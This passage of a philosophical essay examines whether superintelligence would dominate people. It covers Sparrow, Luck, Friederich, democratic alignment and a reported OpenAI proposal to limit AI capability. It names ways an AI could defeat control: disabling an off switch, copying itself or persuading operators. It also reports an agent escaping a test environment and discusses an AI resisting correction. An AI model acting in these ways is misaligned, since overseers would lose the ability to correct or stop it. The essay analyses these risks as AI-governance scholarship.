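The first two steps come from Pettit's theory, which holds that the slave of a kind master is unfree. The third rests on the claims that the AI could interfere in people's choices, because it would be much more capable than they are, and that they would have no control over whether it did.

Sparrow considers several ways the AI's power might be acceptable. It might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow finds some merit in this suggestion, but holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does, and citizens have to be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People could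 not overthrow a superintelligence, although they could argue with it.

Other researchers hope for a guarantee that the AI will never turn against people. Sparrow replies that the AI still could if it wanted to. To leave people free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its understanding of people's interests. An AI that is always right would have no such mistake, but its designers could hardly be sure of that in advance.

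Sparrow also thinks that people would fail the eyeball test because they would have a strong incentive to pander to the AI, much as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. This seems wrong about a perfectly friendly AI. The slave flatters his master because her affection might fade, but an AI that wanted only what was good for people would treat a rude man as well as a polite one. Anyone who knew this would have no good reason for fear or deference, though he would still have no way to change what the AI did.

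Sparrow does not claim to know whether superintelligence is coming, and allows that people should perhaps agree to become its pets in some circumstances. But Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider doing that research.

### If the AI were God

Luck tests the third step by replacing the AI with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and nothing irrational would stop it from taking that action. Sparrow's reasons apply to God at least as well as to the AI, since people could not control God's interference, remove God from power or meet God as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist.

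Luck looks for a difference between God and the AI that would block this conclusion, and finds none. But Luck then revises the first step instead of the third, proposing that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons.

To support this, Luck imagines that a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. The AI stops them if it can act against their interests; otherwise, they go ahead. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is clearly better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

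The comparison with God will not persuade everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God, and people who share that hope can accept the parallel. Believers can point out that nobody decides whether God exists, whereas a few companies or governments would decide to build the AI and everyone else would have to live under it.

The story about the aliens does show that uncontrolled power can be better than a terrible alternative. Republicans already accept that the law should stop people from killing each other, but they want the public to control whoever enforces it. Luck's example removes that option by making all of humanity corrupt. Parents' power is also limited in ways that the AI's would not be. Courts can take children away from abusive parents, and children grow up, while people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

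### Can something without a will be a master?

On Pettit's theory, only an agent can dominate, so an AI with no will of its own could be dangerous without dominating anyone. But an agent in this sense need not be conscious, since companies and states count. An AI that pursued goals, made plans and revised them in response to arguments would probably count too.

Sparrow is unsure whether an AI with built-in limits on what it could want would be an agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If Sparrow's doubt were justified, it would help the AI's defenders, because something that is not an agent cannot dominate anybody. The people who chose the AI's limits might dominate others instead, for as long as they could change those limits. Once nobody could change them, later generations would be stuck with the AI as they might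 be stuck with a changed climate.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination differently, as a profound disrespect that reduces a person to an instrument of someone else's ends. A friendly superintelligence that cared about people's own plans would not dominate them in this sense. But neither would a master who sincerely cared about her slave's plans, so this definition excludes the case of domination that republicans find most compelling.

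### A switch that the AI could disable

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The table compares some ways to achieve corrigibility or something like it.

| Arrangement | What would stop the AI? | What could defeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI promises to obey an order to shut down | Its own decision | A change of mind |
| Training makes it willing to accept correction | Its trained motives | A later change in those motives |
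| People hold a switch outside its control | The people with the switch | The AI disables the switch, copies itself elsewhere or talks them out of using it |
| Other AIs can block it | The other AIs | They side with it, or escape human control themselves |
| Developers limit how capable it is | People and their institutions | Someone builds a more capable one |

The first two arrangements could make harm much less likely, but people would still depend on the AI's goodwill, because nobody could hold a superintelligence to its promise.

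Democracies also depend on goodwill, since an army could usually overthrow the government it serves. But that goodwill is spread among many people, like the goodwill of the Dalit's neighbours, and a general would need thousands of soldiers to join a coup. A single AI would not have to persuade anyone, and thousands of copies of it might all make the same decision.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why a formal power to overrule the AI would not be enough to prevent domination. Central banks can be independent without dominating people partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do, and can roughly understand what the bank is doing. If legislators had to approve a superintelligence's economic plan that they could not understand, they would be voting on trust. Republicans usually respond to an institution that dominates people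 by reforming it, but here the domination comes from the gap in capability, which no reform of the institution would close.

An off switch is also of little use if pressing it would be too dangerous. After the AI had run the power grid and the hospitals for twenty years, there might be nobody left who knew how to run them without it, and shutting it down could then kill more people than leaving it on. For the switch to be a real check, people would have to keep up skills they rarely needed, which would take time and money and bring no visible benefit while the AI behaved well.

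If Sparrow is right about freedom, an AI that is always right about what is good for people would agree, and might want to give up its power over them. It could do so reliably only by making itself less capable or by helping people become capable enough to control it. Either way, it would no longer be the superintelligence that Sparrow objects to. Until then, people would still depend on it to follow through.

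### Would the benefits be worth it?

Sparrow says the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify giving up freedom, but they might be. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If keeping AI under human control delayed a cure by five years, about 50 million people who could have lived would die. It would be hard to justify the delay to one of them if the AI would never have misused its power.

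Sparrow suspects that people who write about the benefits of superintelligence tend to overlook the loss of freedom it would bring, because much of their funding comes from technology companies and their founders. Even if that is true, it doesn't show the benefits are small. A better reply to the argument from benefits is that AI might cure cancer without having uncontrolled power over everyone. People would then have to compare a superintelligence with the best AI they could still overrule, and count only the additional benefits. Those might be modest if the weaker AI found the same cure a year later.

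Pettit thinks freedom matters partly because justice and democracy depend on it. Losing it might also be irreversible, so the people who accepted the bargain would be accepting it for their descendants. These are good reasons for caution, but if everyone could be certain that the AI was friendly and always would be, the lives saved would probably matter more than a power it never used. Nobody is likely to be certain of that before building the AI, and afterwards it might be too late to act on any doubts.

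### A perfectly obedient AI

Many alignment researchers aim for intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its operators want. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in *AI and Ethics* in 2023 that an intent-aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI superior to people in almost every respect, would be catastrophic too, even though people would stay in charge of it. Its operators would gain more power than any existing technology could give them.

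Friederich describes three ways this could go wrong. An operator might use the AI as a weapon, perhaps one more versatile than nuclear missiles. A dictator might use it to find every opponent and defeat every foreign army, and might live much longer with its help. Or a ruler might delegate more and more to the AI until it was in control.

Bostrom distinguishes transition risks, which end once people get through a dangerous change, from state risks, which last as long as a situation does. Friederich argues that misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger nearly disappears once researchers learn how to align AI. Obedient AI is a state risk, because even if the first operators were all decent people, others would eventually replace them. If each year carried a 1% chance that an operator would use it to seize power, the total risk would pass 10% after 11 years and reach about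 63% after a century.

A law could allow only elected leaders to use the AI, and only for certain purposes. But if a leader broke the law, an AI that obeyed its operator would help, like an army loyal to the president instead of the constitution. Friederich also doubts that several operators could keep each other in check as nuclear powers do. A nuclear attack is fairly obvious, whereas an AI attack could be covert and easy to deny.

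In June 2026 OpenAI said it wanted powerful systems to be "aligned with human intent" and did not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. If Friederich is right, these aims conflict unless something limits what the operators may intend.

As an alternative, Friederich tentatively proposes that liberal democracies develop AGI as an "intergenerational social project". The AI would support human welfare and respect human rights, but it would not obey any particular person and would resist anyone who tried to take it over. It would have some preferences of its own, perhaps about how people organise markets or what art they make, and people would freely accommodate them. Friederich calls this symbiosis and compares the AI to a constitutional court and to universities, whose norms of academic freedom help them resist powerful people.

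This would protect people from a dictator, but it brings back Sparrow's problem. An AI that could resist any takeover might also resist a correction that nearly everybody wanted. A constitutional court is less of a threat because its judges retire, legislators can amend the constitution, and the court needs other officials to enforce its rulings. Friederich's AI would need similar limits, such as a rule that it must accept any change approved by parliament, the courts and a referendum, but people would be relying on the AI to obey that rule. Friederich has since come to think that governments may have to slow AGI development radically for the transition to go well.

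Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, likewise argues that humanity and AI should each align with the other's needs. This could be a fair exchange if both can refuse. If people couldn't refuse, accommodating the AI's preferences would be hard to tell from keeping a master happy.

### Voting on the AI's values

If an AI should not simply obey its operators, someone has to choose the values it follows. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare leaving the choice to experts with leaving it to the people affected. They ask when an AI's built-in values coerce its users, and whether choosing those values democratically would make the coercion legitimate.

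One of their examples is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its values forbid it. The assistant restricts what its user can do, though it doesn't order her to become a vegetarian. If this is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's values are coercing her through it.

Whether it is coercion depends on her alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If this assistant is the standard way to shop and she can't avoid it without great hardship, she is no longer free to buy meat. Republican theorists would object earlier than Steingrüber and Baum do, because a company that could impose such a rule whenever it liked would already have power over her.

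Showing that eating meat is wrong might justify the rule, but reasonable people disagree about whether it is wrong, and about whether such questions have correct answers at all. Supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair vote can provide the justification that moral theory can't. According to Steingrüber and Baum, these supporters have to show four things: that an AI's values can coerce people, that this would be unjustified without a vote, that a vote would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem in another way.

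The fourth claim is doubtful, because philosophers have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty. One of them, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose experts give a 70% chance to a theory on which buying the meat has a value of 1, and a 30% chance to one on which it has a value of −10. The expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. If refusing has a value of 0, the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think buying meat is probably fine. The user might reasonably reply that she never agreed to these numbers or the rule.

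Another argument for voting is that large groups make good decisions. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The calculation also assumes that voters don't influence each other, which they do, and that there is a correct answer, which people disagree about. The same argument could also support a vote among experts alone.

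The third claim also has problems. A vote needs rules about who may take part and how to count the votes, and some people could reasonably reject those rules. Another vote to settle the rules would need rules too. The values that everyone shares may be too few to guide an AI, and adding more would again impose some people's values on others.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, and preventing any one AI, or any one set of values, from becoming unavoidable. This is sensible advice for shopping assistants, but a single superintelligence would have no competitors, so nobody could escape its values by switching. If people voted on those values, their choice would also bind everyone born later, unless voters could change it afterwards. A single vote, taken before the AI became too powerful to correct, would give people much less control than they have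 over a government they can vote out.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. They came close to accepting Sparrow's main premise, writing that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

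In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. According to The Decoder, they wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, though they still want to build smarter AI.

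They propose two principles for all the leading AI companies. The companies should limit how smart AI becomes relative to people and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. It also doesn't measure what the model can do to anyone, since a company could give the same model access to a bank or a power station without changing its perplexity.

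In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that may rise later can still restrict companies today. But if companies can raise the limit whenever they agree to, the public depends on their restraint.

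The proposal addresses the gap in capability, which promises and built-in benevolence do not. If AI never became too capable for people to overrule, Sparrow's argument would not apply to it. Whether the proposal achieves this depends on why the limits rise. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that they can rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety measures increases. The first reason is compatible with Sparrow's view, because the gap need not widen. The second is compatible only if the safety measures help people stop the AI. Companies that raised the limits because they had become more confident that the AI was friendly would be making the mistake Sparrow describes.

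Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. People need to monitor models to control them, but they could see what a model is doing and still be unable to control it. For now, companies can stop their own models. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable ones in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. However, the company made that decision itself, and says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

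Legal limits with independent inspectors would give the public more control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published detailed proposals for legislation to slow frontier AI on the same day, whereas Altman and Brockman did not mention governments. But enforcement could create a new power over people. In 2023 Altman and his colleagues warned that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Inspecting a few dozen enormous data centres would be far less intrusive. However, Altman and his colleagues also noted that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year. If that continued, inspectors might eventually have to monitor small companies and private computers too.
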